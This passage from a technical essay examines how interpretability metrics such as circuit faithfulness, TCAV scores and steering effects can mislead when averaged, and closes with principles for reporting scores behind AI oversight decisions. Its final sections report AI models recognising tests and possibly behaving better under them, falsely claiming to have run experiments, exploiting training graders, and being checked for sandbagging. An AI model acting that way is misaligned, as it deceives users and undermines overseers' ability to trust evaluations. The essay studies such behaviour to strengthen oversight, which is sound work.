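The average error is 3 before and after the swap, so the explanation passes, although the swap changed half of the answers. The changes in error could cancel only because the model made mistakes to begin with. If its answers had all been correct, every change would have increased the error. Language models almost never predict text perfectly, so such cancellation is possible whenever researchers judge an explanation by average loss. Comparing the outputs before and after the swap on each input would reveal the changed answers.

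### One score for many circuit sizes

Faithfulness depends on the size of a circuit as well as on the prompts, and a circuit that contains every edge is perfectly faithful by definition. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore test each circuit-finding method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, their two scores are

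$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR stands for the integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD stands for the integrated circuit-model distance, and zero is best.

CPR is for finding the parts of a model that help it perform a task, while CMD is for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the effects of parts that work against the right answer. For example, a circuit without the two heads in GPT-2 small that work against the right name can favor that name more strongly than the full model does. If the circuit's faithfulness is 1.5, the extra 0.5 raises CPR, but it worsens CMD as much as a faithfulness of 0.5 would.

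Mueller and colleagues build a different circuit for each metric, keeping the edges with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. Methods can rank very differently on the two metrics.

| Model and task | Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | patching each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 small, names | training a mask to preserve behaviour | 0.97 | 0.03 |
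| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | scoring neurons with averaged gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | scoring edges with EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The two methods for GPT-2 small have nearly the same CMD, but one has more than twice the other's CPR. For Llama, the method with the best CPR has a much worse CMD than EAP.

Both scores depend mostly on very large circuits. Mueller and colleagues approximate the integrals by joining the ten points with straight lines. This gives the circuits with 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges 85% of the weight, while the four smallest circuits, with up to 1% of the edges, together get 1.4%. The full model alone gets 25%, which explains why random circuits typically have a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

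A method that recovered nothing at any circuit size up to 1% and was perfect at every larger size would have a CMD of 0.014. Several of the best results in the benchmark are about 0.01, so a score like that doesn't show whether the small circuits, which people have the best chance of understanding, work at all. Readers would need the whole curve to check this.

CMD takes the absolute value of the error at each circuit size, so errors at different sizes can't cancel. But each $f(k)$ already combines all the prompts into one number, so a circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others can still have a CMD of zero.

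The public leaderboard compresses the results further. One of its two overall columns passes each score through an S-shaped curve before averaging over models and tasks, so that no single result dominates. The curve turns a perfect CMD of 0 into 0.5 and a typical random CMD of 0.75 into 0.68, so the range from perfect to random takes up less than a fifth of the scale.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that a more faithful circuit sometimes performs worse on new data than a less faithful one of the same size, even when the same method found both for the same task. For one method, with zeros as the replacement, the more faithful circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse in the pairs where this happened. That average leaves out the pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly, so the average loss from relying on faithfulness would be smaller.

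### Comparing a circuit with alternatives

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of something else. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for such comparisons and applied them to six published circuits, two of which were in small models that researchers had built from known programs.

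Their equivalence test assumes that if a circuit is as good as the model, each should do better on about half of the prompts. A circuit passes if the share of prompts on which it does better is within 10 percentage points of 50%. The "John and Mary" circuit did better on 24% of prompts, and the three other circuits from trained models on 3% to 10%, so none passed. Because the "John and Mary" circuit did better than the model on some prompts and worse on others, its average faithfulness does involve some cancellation.

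This test counts signs, as TCAV does, so it also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is 0.001 logits weaker than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that is 5 logits stronger on half the prompts and 5 weaker on the rest would pass. An exact copy of the model would never do better than the model, so its share would be 0%. Shi and colleagues therefore couldn't apply the count to the two circuits from known programs, which match their models exactly.

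The "John and Mary" circuit failed two other strict tests. The first checks whether the rest of the model still contains information about the task after researchers ablate the circuit, and the rest of the model did. The second checks for unnecessary edges by comparing the effect of removing each edge with the effect of removing a randomly added edge. Researchers could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges, and about 50% of the edges in the years circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

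A more lenient test compares the circuit with 100 random ones. For this test, Shi and colleagues measure faithfulness by the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's on each prompt, so errors can't cancel. The "John and Mary" circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size can still lack a few edges that the task depends on. But it shows that the circuit is far from an arbitrary part of the model, even though it fails all three strict tests.

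Removing a circuit was a poor test of its quality. On both the names and years tasks, replacing the circuit's activations with those from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations.

### Faithfulness in the worst case

Researchers who follow Miller and colleagues' advice to report the worst case should use the gap in logits, because the worst prompt by percentage will often be one on which the model had almost no preference. The largest gap among the tested prompts is still a lower limit on the largest possible gap. If a circuit fails on one prompt in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including no failures.

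*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for a mathematical guarantee instead. It defines a region $Z$ that includes the tested inputs and all small changes to them, and requires that

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z,$$

where $f_C$ is the circuit's output, $f_G$ is the model's, and $\delta$ is the largest gap the researcher will accept. Errors can't cancel, because nothing is averaged, and a near-zero denominator can't distort the result, because there is no division. The limit $\delta$ is also in the units of the model's output.

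The guarantee depends on the fixed values that replace the activations outside the circuit, and it applies only inside the chosen region. For an image, the region could include every slightly lighter or darker version of it. A small region around a prompt wouldn't normally include the same request in different words, so a circuit with this guarantee could still fail on another prompt template.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee about which components belong to the circuit. The method repeatedly deletes random examples from the dataset and finds the circuit again. If a component is included or excluded consistently enough, the method certifies that this result would hold after a limited number of changes to the dataset. Otherwise it leaves the component undecided. This addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured, but it doesn't bound the circuit's error on any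 prompt.

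## Concept scores checked against known effects

Researchers can check a circuit by comparing its output with the full model's. They usually have nothing to check a concept score against, because they don't know how much the concept matters to the model, for example how much stripes matter to a zebra classifier. A few research groups have therefore built test cases in which they know the right answer or can measure it.

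These tests help to separate two kinds of error. If the concept direction doesn't represent the concept, the sensitivity for each input is wrong, and no way of combining the sensitivities will fix that. If the sensitivities are right but the final number is still misleading, the error comes from how they were combined. A gradient can also poorly predict the effect of a larger change, and this is sometimes hard to tell apart from a bad direction.

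### A caption that should count against the class

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using photographs with a word written across them. The word always matched the animal, so a network that uses the words should treat the word "cat" as evidence against the label "dog".

To represent the caption, the researchers scrambled the pixels of some images and wrote the word on top. They then measured the sensitivity of the "dog" output to the caption "cat" on photographs with all four combinations of animal and caption. The sensitivity was positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score would be 1, the strongest possible evidence that the caption "cat" favours "dog".

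The mean and median of these sensitivities would also be positive, so the choice of summary score doesn't explain this error. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili attribute the error to the gradient. They got similar results when they replaced the linear caption classifier with a nonlinear one. But the concept examples may also be at fault. Scrambled pixels look nothing like a photograph, so a direction that picks out a caption on scrambled pixels may represent something else on a photograph.

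The test also depends on the network having used the captions, which the training data encouraged but didn't guarantee. The best evidence is the researchers' own measure, which compares the network's "dog" predictions with those of a separate caption classifier. It is about 0.5 if the two are unrelated and close to 1 if a "dog" prediction rules out the caption "cat". The result was 0.96. Half of the test photographs had the wrong caption, so this is hard to explain unless the network relied on the word. If every caption had matched its photograph, a network that ignored captions could have produced the same result. Swapping the caption on one photograph and recording the change in the "dog" logit would test this more directly and also measure the size of the effect.

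### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

*CEBaB* takes this direct approach with text. It starts with 2,299 restaurant reviews, which people were paid to rewrite so that only one aspect changed: food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one from one to five stars.

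For any model that predicts the star rating, the true effect of an edit is the difference between the model's outputs on the two versions. When the food went from bad to good, the rating predicted by BERT, an early language model, rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in the human rating. For noise, the predicted rating rose by 0.75 stars and the human rating by 0.72.

The researchers then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect on each review. For TCAV, they used the raw sensitivities, rescaled with tanh, instead of the TCAV score. They measured error in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the predicted and true changes in the probabilities of the five possible star ratings, the size error compares only the size of those changes, and the total error reflects both. The table gives some of the results for BERT, where lower is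 better.

| Method | Cosine distance | Size error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TCAV sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| removing the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| comparison with a similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

TCAV did no better than chance at predicting the direction of the effect, both for this model and for the three others tested. The last method in the table is a simple baseline. It finds a different review that has the aspects the edited version should have, then takes the difference between the model's outputs on that review and on the original. It predicted the size of the effect better than any other method.

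The researchers left the cause of TCAV's poor result open, but their description of the method suggests one. They trained each CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't, so the "food" direction points towards talking about food, whether the food was good or bad. When a review doesn't mention food, adding praise for it raises BERT's rating by 0.82 stars on average, and adding a complaint lowers it by 1.00. TCAV has only one sensitivity for both edits. If the two effects were exact opposites, their cosine distances from the prediction would be $1 - \cos\theta$ and $1 + \cos\theta$, which average to exactly 1 whatever the prediction is.

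The sizes were probably wrong for a different reason, which is that TCAV predicted almost no change for most reviews. If a method always predicted no change, its size error and total error would both equal the average size of the true effect, and TCAV's two errors are close, at 0.78 and 0.82. This would also explain why TCAV seemed to do well when the model only had to label reviews as positive or negative. Its size error there was 0.30, against 0.52 for random guesses, but predicting almost no change gives a small error when most edits barely change the output.

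Keeping the magnitude, as earlier sections recommend, wasn't enough here because the sensitivities measured the wrong thing, in an arbitrary unit. *CEBaB* is from 2022 and its models are small and old, but this problem doesn't depend on model size. Anyone who trains a CAV on texts that mention a topic and then reads the score as the effect of a favourable mention will make the same mistake.

### Why an accurate classifier can give a bad direction

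A CAV can also point the wrong way even when the examples are well chosen. *Navigating Neural Space* attributes this to using a classifier's weights as the concept direction. The classifier has to tell two groups of examples apart, and the weights that do this best may draw on neurons unrelated to the concept.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the true direction is $(1, 0)$. Both neurons also vary for unrelated reasons, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A good classifier will subtract half of the second neuron from the first, because this cancels some of the shared noise and reduces the variance from 1 to 0.75. Its weights point along

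$$(1, -0.5).$$

Suppose the class logit depends only on the second neuron and rises by 1 for each unit increase in that neuron's activation. The concept has no effect on the class. But when the classifier's direction is scaled to length 1, the sensitivity along it is −0.45 for every input, so the TCAV score is 0. If the noise in the two neurons were negatively correlated instead, the classifier would add half of the second neuron's activation and the score would be 1.

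The researchers instead use the difference of means, which they call a pattern CAV. In the example, this approaches $(1, 0)$ as the number of examples grows, and the sensitivity approaches zero. That corrects the direction, but the TCAV score at this linear step is still 1 or 0. They avoid this problem in their own version of the experiment by plotting the sensitivity itself.

The pattern is also less affected by differences in scale between neurons. If someone doubles a neuron's activations and halves the weights applied to them, the network's outputs stay the same. The neuron's entry in the pattern doubles and its gradient halves, so its contribution to the sensitivity doesn't change. In ordinary logistic regression, the classifier's weight for that neuron also halves, so the contribution falls to a quarter. If this neuron originally contributed +2 and another contributed −1, the sensitivity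 would go from +1 to −0.5, and the TCAV score could flip even though the network's outputs are the same.

To test the two methods on real networks, the researchers generated cartoon birds of ten species. A single part defined each species, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and all the other parts were random. A network could identify a species only from its defining part, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, scores from pattern CAVs differed from 0.5 by the maximum possible amount, 0.5, while scores from classifier CAVs differed by less. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum.

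The usual checks would not have caught the weaker results. Most of the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new images, and nearly all the scores differed significantly from 0.5. In VGG16, the classifier CAVs picked up enough noise from irrelevant parts of some pictures to outweigh the positive response to the wing, making the total sensitivity negative.

Using the distance from 0.5 makes such errors harder to see. If a species' defining part never counted in its favour, the part would score 0, but its distance would also be 0.5 and look like a perfect result. The averages could therefore understate how often the classifier CAVs pointed the wrong way.

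The researchers also measured the true directions, using pairs of images that were identical except for the concept. Pattern CAVs matched these directions better at every convolutional layer of VGG16 on all three controlled datasets, while classifiers were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. High accuracy shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but not that the CAV points towards the concept.

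### Concepts that occur together

Taking a difference of averages doesn't separate two concepts that usually appear together, because the averages differ in both. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with computer-generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination was equally common, and another on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. Both networks learned to detect striped triangles, a task for which colour was irrelevant by definition.

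In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, red also had high scores, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become more alike. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the high score for red was misleading, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles and so probably didn't need the colour.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. In the second set of pictures, every red shape was a triangle, so a network could have used red as extra evidence without making any mistakes. Showing the network a red striped square would help determine whether it did.

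If they are right, the error is in the CAV's direction, but the sign count makes it look worse. Even if the CAV for red leaned only slightly towards triangles and had much smaller sensitivity, both concepts could score 1, as stripes and grassland did.

A CAV can also represent a concept in only one part of an image. Nicolson and colleagues trained separate CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right, then tested a network that had to find striped triangles on the left. Left-hand stripes had high scores, but the scores for right-hand stripes often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. These scores were correct, because the network was supposed to treat the two sides differently. But if a CAV is labelled only "stripes", someone whose example pictures happened to have their stripes on the right might conclude that the network ignores stripes.

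To test a CAV for position dependence, Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each region of the image. If the lengths are very uneven, the CAV depends on position.

### The skin-lesion case

Both problems can affect medical uses. Nicolson and colleagues tested their melanoma network for rulers and also for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks or blood vessels. Nobody knows how much the network depends on each sign, so testing for these signs can reveal bad directions but can't measure how far the scores are from the true values.

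Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers. But when the researchers used random skin images for contrast, the CAV classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they instead used images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature.

The CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels should have pointed away from each other, but their cosine was 0.11. The CAV for regular vessels had a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. This is probably because both CAVs used the same contrast images, so each partly represented the difference between those images and all the others. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

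The scores were similar with both sets of contrast images, even though the accuracy of the CAVs differed. The scores also agreed across layers, across methods and with medical opinion, but this agreement did not show that the CAVs represented the right concepts. Comparing the CAVs of opposite concepts revealed the problem with little extra work.

### The right direction and a misleading score

A researcher can isolate errors of summary only when the direction is correct. *Navigating Neural Space* contains such a case, although the paper uses it for another purpose. The researchers added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-image dataset, and to no other class, so that networks would learn it as a shortcut. They then measured the drop in accuracy when every test image had a timestamp.

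They also calculated TCAV scores without estimating a CAV, using the exact difference between each picture's activations with and without the timestamp. The table compares the loss of accuracy with how far the TCAV score is from 0.5.

| Network | Accuracy, no timestamps | Accuracy, all with timestamps | Distance of score from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
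| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The timestamp lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 34 percentage points, but the model's score was only 0.04 away from 0.5, the value that supposedly indicates no influence. EfficientNet-B0 lost about as much accuracy, but its score was nearly ten times as far from 0.5. VGG16 lost the most accuracy, yet its score was the second closest to 0.5.

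In another experiment, the researchers pasted real plasters from some of the skin images onto test pictures. This lowered ResNet50's accuracy by only 5 points, from 0.87 to 0.82, but the score was 0.27 away from 0.5, which would suggest that the plasters affected the model far more than the timestamps did.

Because the direction was exact, the cause must lie in the count, the gradient or both. A score near 0.5 can result from strong sensitivities with opposite signs. It can also result from sensitivities close to zero at the original picture, if the network responds sharply only once most of the timestamp is present. The sizes of the sensitivities would help distinguish these explanations.

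The TCAV score was also a poor guide when the researchers tried to remove the shortcut. They retrained each network with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along a CAV for the timestamp. In VGG16, a pattern CAV raised the accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 0.28 to 0.69, while a CAV from logistic regression raised it only to 0.37. But the TCAV score ended closer to 0.5 with logistic regression (0.07 away) than with the pattern CAV (0.10 away). Someone choosing between the two retrained networks by TCAV score would have picked the logistic regression one, which still depended heavily on the timestamp.

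Pairs of images like these make a concept direction unnecessary, because running the network on both versions of a picture gives the timestamp's effect on that picture in logits. The researchers had already computed the activations for both versions. CAVs are most useful, and hardest to check, when such pairs are hard to make.

### Inputs that move the other way

A sensitivity estimates the effect of a tiny change in a language model's activations along a concept direction. In steering, the researcher actually changes the activations, adding a multiple of the direction while the model is answering to make some behaviour more or less likely. The researcher can then measure the effect on each input without using a gradient.

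Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined these effects one input at a time. They built the steering vectors from questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour of interest. On many of the datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs, which they call anti-steerable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that looks for the causes of this unreliability in the models' activations, notes that Tan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, both now several generations old.

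Much of the variation came from question format. The effect often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled "A" or "B", or began with "Yes" or "No", even though the training questions were balanced. An average can conceal this. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 logits to the answer that shows the behaviour, and also adds 1 logit to whichever answer is labelled "A".

| Label of the desired answer | Effect of the behaviour | Effect of the label | Total |
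|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| B | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

If the labels are equally common, their effects cancel and the average is +0.5, which is the correct effect of the behaviour by itself. But no question has a total effect of +0.5, and on half of the questions the vector makes the desired answer less likely. Balancing the labels hides the vector's unwanted preference for "A" by removing it from the average, but the preference still affects every individual answer.

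In this case, counting signs would be more informative than averaging. The fraction positive is 0.5, so the researcher would see that the vector fails on half of the questions, whereas the mean suggests a modest success. The count still wouldn't show that the successes are three times as large as the failures, or that the label determines whether the vector succeeds. To see that, the researcher has to group the measured effects by label, as Tan and colleagues did.

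The label effects explained much of the variation but not all of it, and Tan and colleagues suspect that models have other biases of this kind. Balancing the prompts can cancel only the biases a researcher already knows about. Users' real questions won't be balanced in the same way, so even an average may not carry over to them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that the average effects were consistently smaller when the prompts contained extra instructions for or against the behaviour. The vectors carried over best when people needed them least, that is, when the model already showed the behaviour without steering.

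For some behaviours, the median effect of steering was near zero, which is as ambiguous as a TCAV score of 0.5. The vector might do almost nothing, or it might push half of the answers strongly in one direction and half strongly in the other. Leaving it switched on might be safe in the first case but not in the second.

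## Principles for scores that oversight decisions can rest on

Some oversight decisions are small, such as whether to leave a steering vector on. In larger ones, a developer, supervisor or hospital has to approve, restrict or reject a whole system. In 2025 and 2026, interpretability results began to influence these larger decisions, often as averages or a handful of examples.

### What developers and supervisors report

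AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first in which the company used tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal parts.

By June 2026, Anthropic was using these tools to help justify trusting its other tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one language model, reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested, so it might behave better in tests than in real use. The researchers were still fairly confident that they could detect major problems. One of their four reasons was that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested generally changed its behaviour only a little.

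The researchers steered the model away from three directions linked to awareness of testing and, as controls, from five unrelated directions. They used 200 scenarios, with extra weight on those in which the model tended to mention being tested. They published average scores for misbehaviour, a breakdown into six kinds and 95% confidence intervals, but not how the changes were spread over the scenarios. On a 10-point scale, an average rise of 0.1 could mean a rise of 0.1 points in all 200 scenarios or of 4 points in only five. The researchers read the transcripts with the largest effects and found that the model often noticed a concern in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. A reader would also want to know how many such transcripts there were.

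Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version relies on examples instead. Researchers used a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions, and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model wrote. They list ten patterns, including knowingly making something up. In one case, the model told a user that its new strategy for a browser game won "decisively" in its runs, but it had not run anything. The tool's descriptions mentioned an invented experiment.

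Anthropic concludes that none of the ten patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. It describes two examples in detail but doesn't say how often any pattern occurred. Counts alone wouldn't show how common the patterns are in normal use, because the company's monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning and most came from an early version of the model. Such a sample is still good for finding rare problems.

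Financial supervisors also ask for explanations. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that insurers could allow a complex AI system only if its users also apply tools such as Shapley values or LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simpler model. The association adds that users should recognise the tools' limitations.

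Shapley values and LIME produce separate scores for each input, so a condition that only names these methods doesn't specify how to summarize the scores. An insurer could present a bar chart of mean absolute Shapley values, which may show equal bars for a feature that affects everyone alike and a feature that raises the prediction for some people and lowers it for others.

A bank needs permission from the euro area's central bank, the ECB, before it can use its own models to calculate certain risks for regulatory purposes (ECB, 2025). A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), reports that a new section of the guide is meant to ensure that machine-learning models are "adequately explainable". Schnoor and colleagues say that concept scores are entering regulated settings too, and warn that a score that changes between reruns can reverse a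 conclusion without anyone noticing.

### State the decision first

The insurance supervisors have two worries that require different numbers. A model nobody understands might underprice risks and reduce an insurer's profits, or it might discriminate unlawfully against customers.

Pricing errors add up across customers. If a model charges 100,000 customers an average of €5 too little, the insurer loses €500,000 however the errors are spread, so the mean is the right summary of the insurer's loss. But overcharging one customer because of their ethnicity doesn't become acceptable if another customer pays less. To enforce a ban on using a trait, a supervisor needs to see the tail, meaning the inputs with the largest effects, even if the mean is close to zero.

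A researcher who only wants to decide which of 50 features to study next can rank them by mean absolute effect. A feature with rare, large effects may rank too low, but the researcher can correct that later with little effort.

Without a stated purpose, people can also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no agreed definition of explainability. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and a British regulator as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A table of effects in logits might meet the American definition but not the British one.

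This principle is hard to apply because one set of measurements often has to inform several decisions, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee them all. Keeping the per-input scores solves much of this problem, because someone with a different question can compute a different summary later.

### One effect, six summaries

Suppose a supervisor has banned lenders from using nationality. To check a lending model, the lender takes 1,000 random applications, changes only the nationality in each, and records how much the logit for refusal rises. The rise is 0.02 logits for 980 applicants and 3 logits for the other 20.

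| Summary | Value | What a reviewer would conclude from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction positive | 1.0 | Nationality counts against everyone, by an unknown amount |
| Median | 0.02 logits | The odds of refusal rise by 2%, which hardly matters |
| Mean | 0.08 logits | The odds of refusal rise by 8%, a small effect |
| 95th percentile | 0.02 logits | The effect is tiny even near the top of the range |
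| Largest effect | 3 logits | At least one applicant's odds of refusal rise twentyfold |
| Share above 1 logit | 2% (95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%) | Nationality has a large effect on about one applicant in 50 |

The mean is four times the effect on most applicants and about a fortieth of the effect on the other 20. Those 20 applicants account for 75% of the total effect, but a reviewer who saw only the mean, the median and the 95th percentile would probably approve the model.

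A reviewer who saw the fraction positive might reject it, but that score is a poor reason to do so, because an effect of 0.02 logits on all 1,000 applicants would also score 1.0. The last two rows both show that there are large effects, and the share also shows how common they are. If the lender receives 100,000 similar applications a year, nationality would have a large effect on roughly 1,300 to 3,100 of them.

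### Units a reader can interpret

The reviewer could interpret these numbers because they were in logits, which convert into odds. A good report would also convert them into probabilities for one or two typical applicants, because adding 3 logits can raise the probability of refusal from 20% to 83% or from 99% to only 99.95%.

Scores in other units measure different things. To measure a model's awareness that it was being tested, Anthropic compared its probes' readings with readings from real coding sessions and expressed the difference in standard deviations. This difference shows how unusual a reading is but not how much the awareness changes what the model does, so the researchers also needed the steering experiment.

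For a model that writes long answers, there may be no single logit to measure. Someone has to choose an outcome, such as whether the model followed a harmful instruction, and often another model has to grade it. The effect is then measured in points on the grader's scale, and whoever reports it should describe what a one-point difference looks like.

### The whole distribution, including its worst part

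The 95th percentile missed the 20 applicants because they made up only 2% of the sample. A percentile can't reveal a group smaller than the share of inputs above it. The average would have been 3 logits over the worst 1% of inputs and 1.2 over the worst 5%.

A histogram avoids choosing a percentile but can still make rare large effects easy to miss. If the bar for 980 applicants is 10 centimetres tall, the bar for the other 20 is about 2 millimetres. A logarithmic scale makes the small bar easier to see. A list of the 20 cases may be more useful, since a reviewer can read those applications and check whether the large effects are data errors.

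The June card gives a good example of showing a full distribution. Anthropic tested how well two internal measures could distinguish each test scenario from real coding sessions, and plotted every scenario separately. Many scenarios were easy to distinguish with the tool that describes activations in English, but few were easier to distinguish with probes. The two measures differed most on scenarios built from real sessions, which were harder to distinguish with probes. A single average for each measure would have hidden where they differed.

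Developers can't always publish every score. Loan applications are confidential, and a developer may not want to publish its test prompts. It can instead publish a histogram, the share of scores above a threshold and the largest effect, which reveal much less about individuals than a full list does. The reviewer can still inspect the list in private.

### Subgroups and false patterns

The supervisor would also want to know who the 20 applicants are. If all 20 were among the sample's 25 self-employed people under 30, the problem would affect 80% of that group and nobody else. The lender could then look for the cause in the data on young self-employed people.

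When Anthropic studied whether its model paid attention to the automated graders that score its work during training, it divided coding tasks into those with a high and a low risk that the model would exploit the grader. Signs that the model was aware of the grader were more common in the high-risk tasks, and signs that it was trying to exploit the grader occurred almost only there. A single rate for all coding tasks would have depended mainly on the proportion of high-risk tasks in the sample.

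When nobody knows which groups matter, a computer can search for them, as the regional methods for feature effects do. But a search can also find patterns that are due only to chance. If a researcher tests 40 unrelated groups at the 5% level and none truly differs, the test will produce two false findings on average, and the chance of at least one is 87%.

One remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. With 40 tests, a level of 0.125% (5% divided by 40) keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but it makes real differences in small groups harder to detect. Another remedy is to treat the results of the first search as suspicions and test them on new data, which is often much easier with a model than with people. In the lending case, the lender could run 200 more applications from young self-employed people through the model, which would make it obvious if the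 true rate in that group were 2% instead of 80%.

### Intervals and stable results

A 95% interval shows how precisely a sample measures a quantity, but not whether that quantity is the right one to measure. In the lending case, the interval for the mean is about 0.05 to 0.11 logits. With 100,000 applicants it would be ten times narrower, but the mean still wouldn't describe the effect on any individual applicant.

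Intervals are harder to give for a circuit, because the result is a set of connections instead of a number. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend finding the circuit again on at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and reporting how much the results differ. They tentatively set the bar for a stable circuit at a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 over all pairs of these circuits. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each share about 89. Researchers whose circuits fall below the bar should say that the structure may be unreliable.

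Méloux and colleagues stress that the field still needs to discuss where such a bar should be. Like other averages, the mean can also hide differences between results. If 50 resamples give one circuit, 50 give another, and the two circuits have an index of 0.65, the mean over all pairs is 0.82, which passes despite the two distinct results. For GPT-2 small, the researchers sometimes found several peaks in the distribution of the index. This could mean that several different circuits fit the data, or that a few borderline edges keep entering and leaving the circuit. A plot of the index for all pairs would at least alert readers to the question.

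They also recommend reporting the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the circuit's error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers. This ratio can mislead when errors are small. On average across models and tasks, resampled prompts gave an error of 44% and a coefficient of 0.123, while paraphrased prompts gave 15% and 0.134. The paraphrased circuits look slightly less stable by this measure, even though their error typically varied by only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for resampling. Reporting the mean error and its standard deviation separately would avoid this problem.

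Resampling doesn't test the researcher's choices. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to justify their settings, try others, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under some of them. They also suggest varying the strength of the intervention. When they corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs with random noise, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a noise level of around 0.2. A circuit found at one noise level may therefore not describe the model at another.

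All this takes at least 100 times as much compute as finding one circuit. That is a lot for an exploratory study of a large model, but it is easier to justify if a company plans to cite the circuit as evidence that the model is safe.

### When there are no failures

A test with no failures also has an interval. If a failure occurs on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent inputs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures satisfies

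$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This is the rule of three. After 1,000 inputs without a failure, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For a system that handles a million similar requests a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures a day.

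The September card gives a real case, although it concerns transcripts instead of activations. Anthropic wanted to know whether its model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous abilities. Another model graded 800 randomly chosen transcripts and rated none above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.4% of transcripts would get a higher rating.

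That bound covers 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests combined. Calculated separately, the bounds are 0.6% for biology and 1% for cybersecurity. The biology transcripts also came from a version of the model without its usual training to avoid harm, so they are weaker evidence about the released model.

The rule assumes independent inputs and a perfect detector. If 800 transcripts came from 40 questions with 20 attempts each, and the model treated a given question the same way on every attempt, there would be only 40 independent inputs and the bound would be about 7%. If the grader missed half the real cases, the bound on actual sandbagging would double to about 0.75%.

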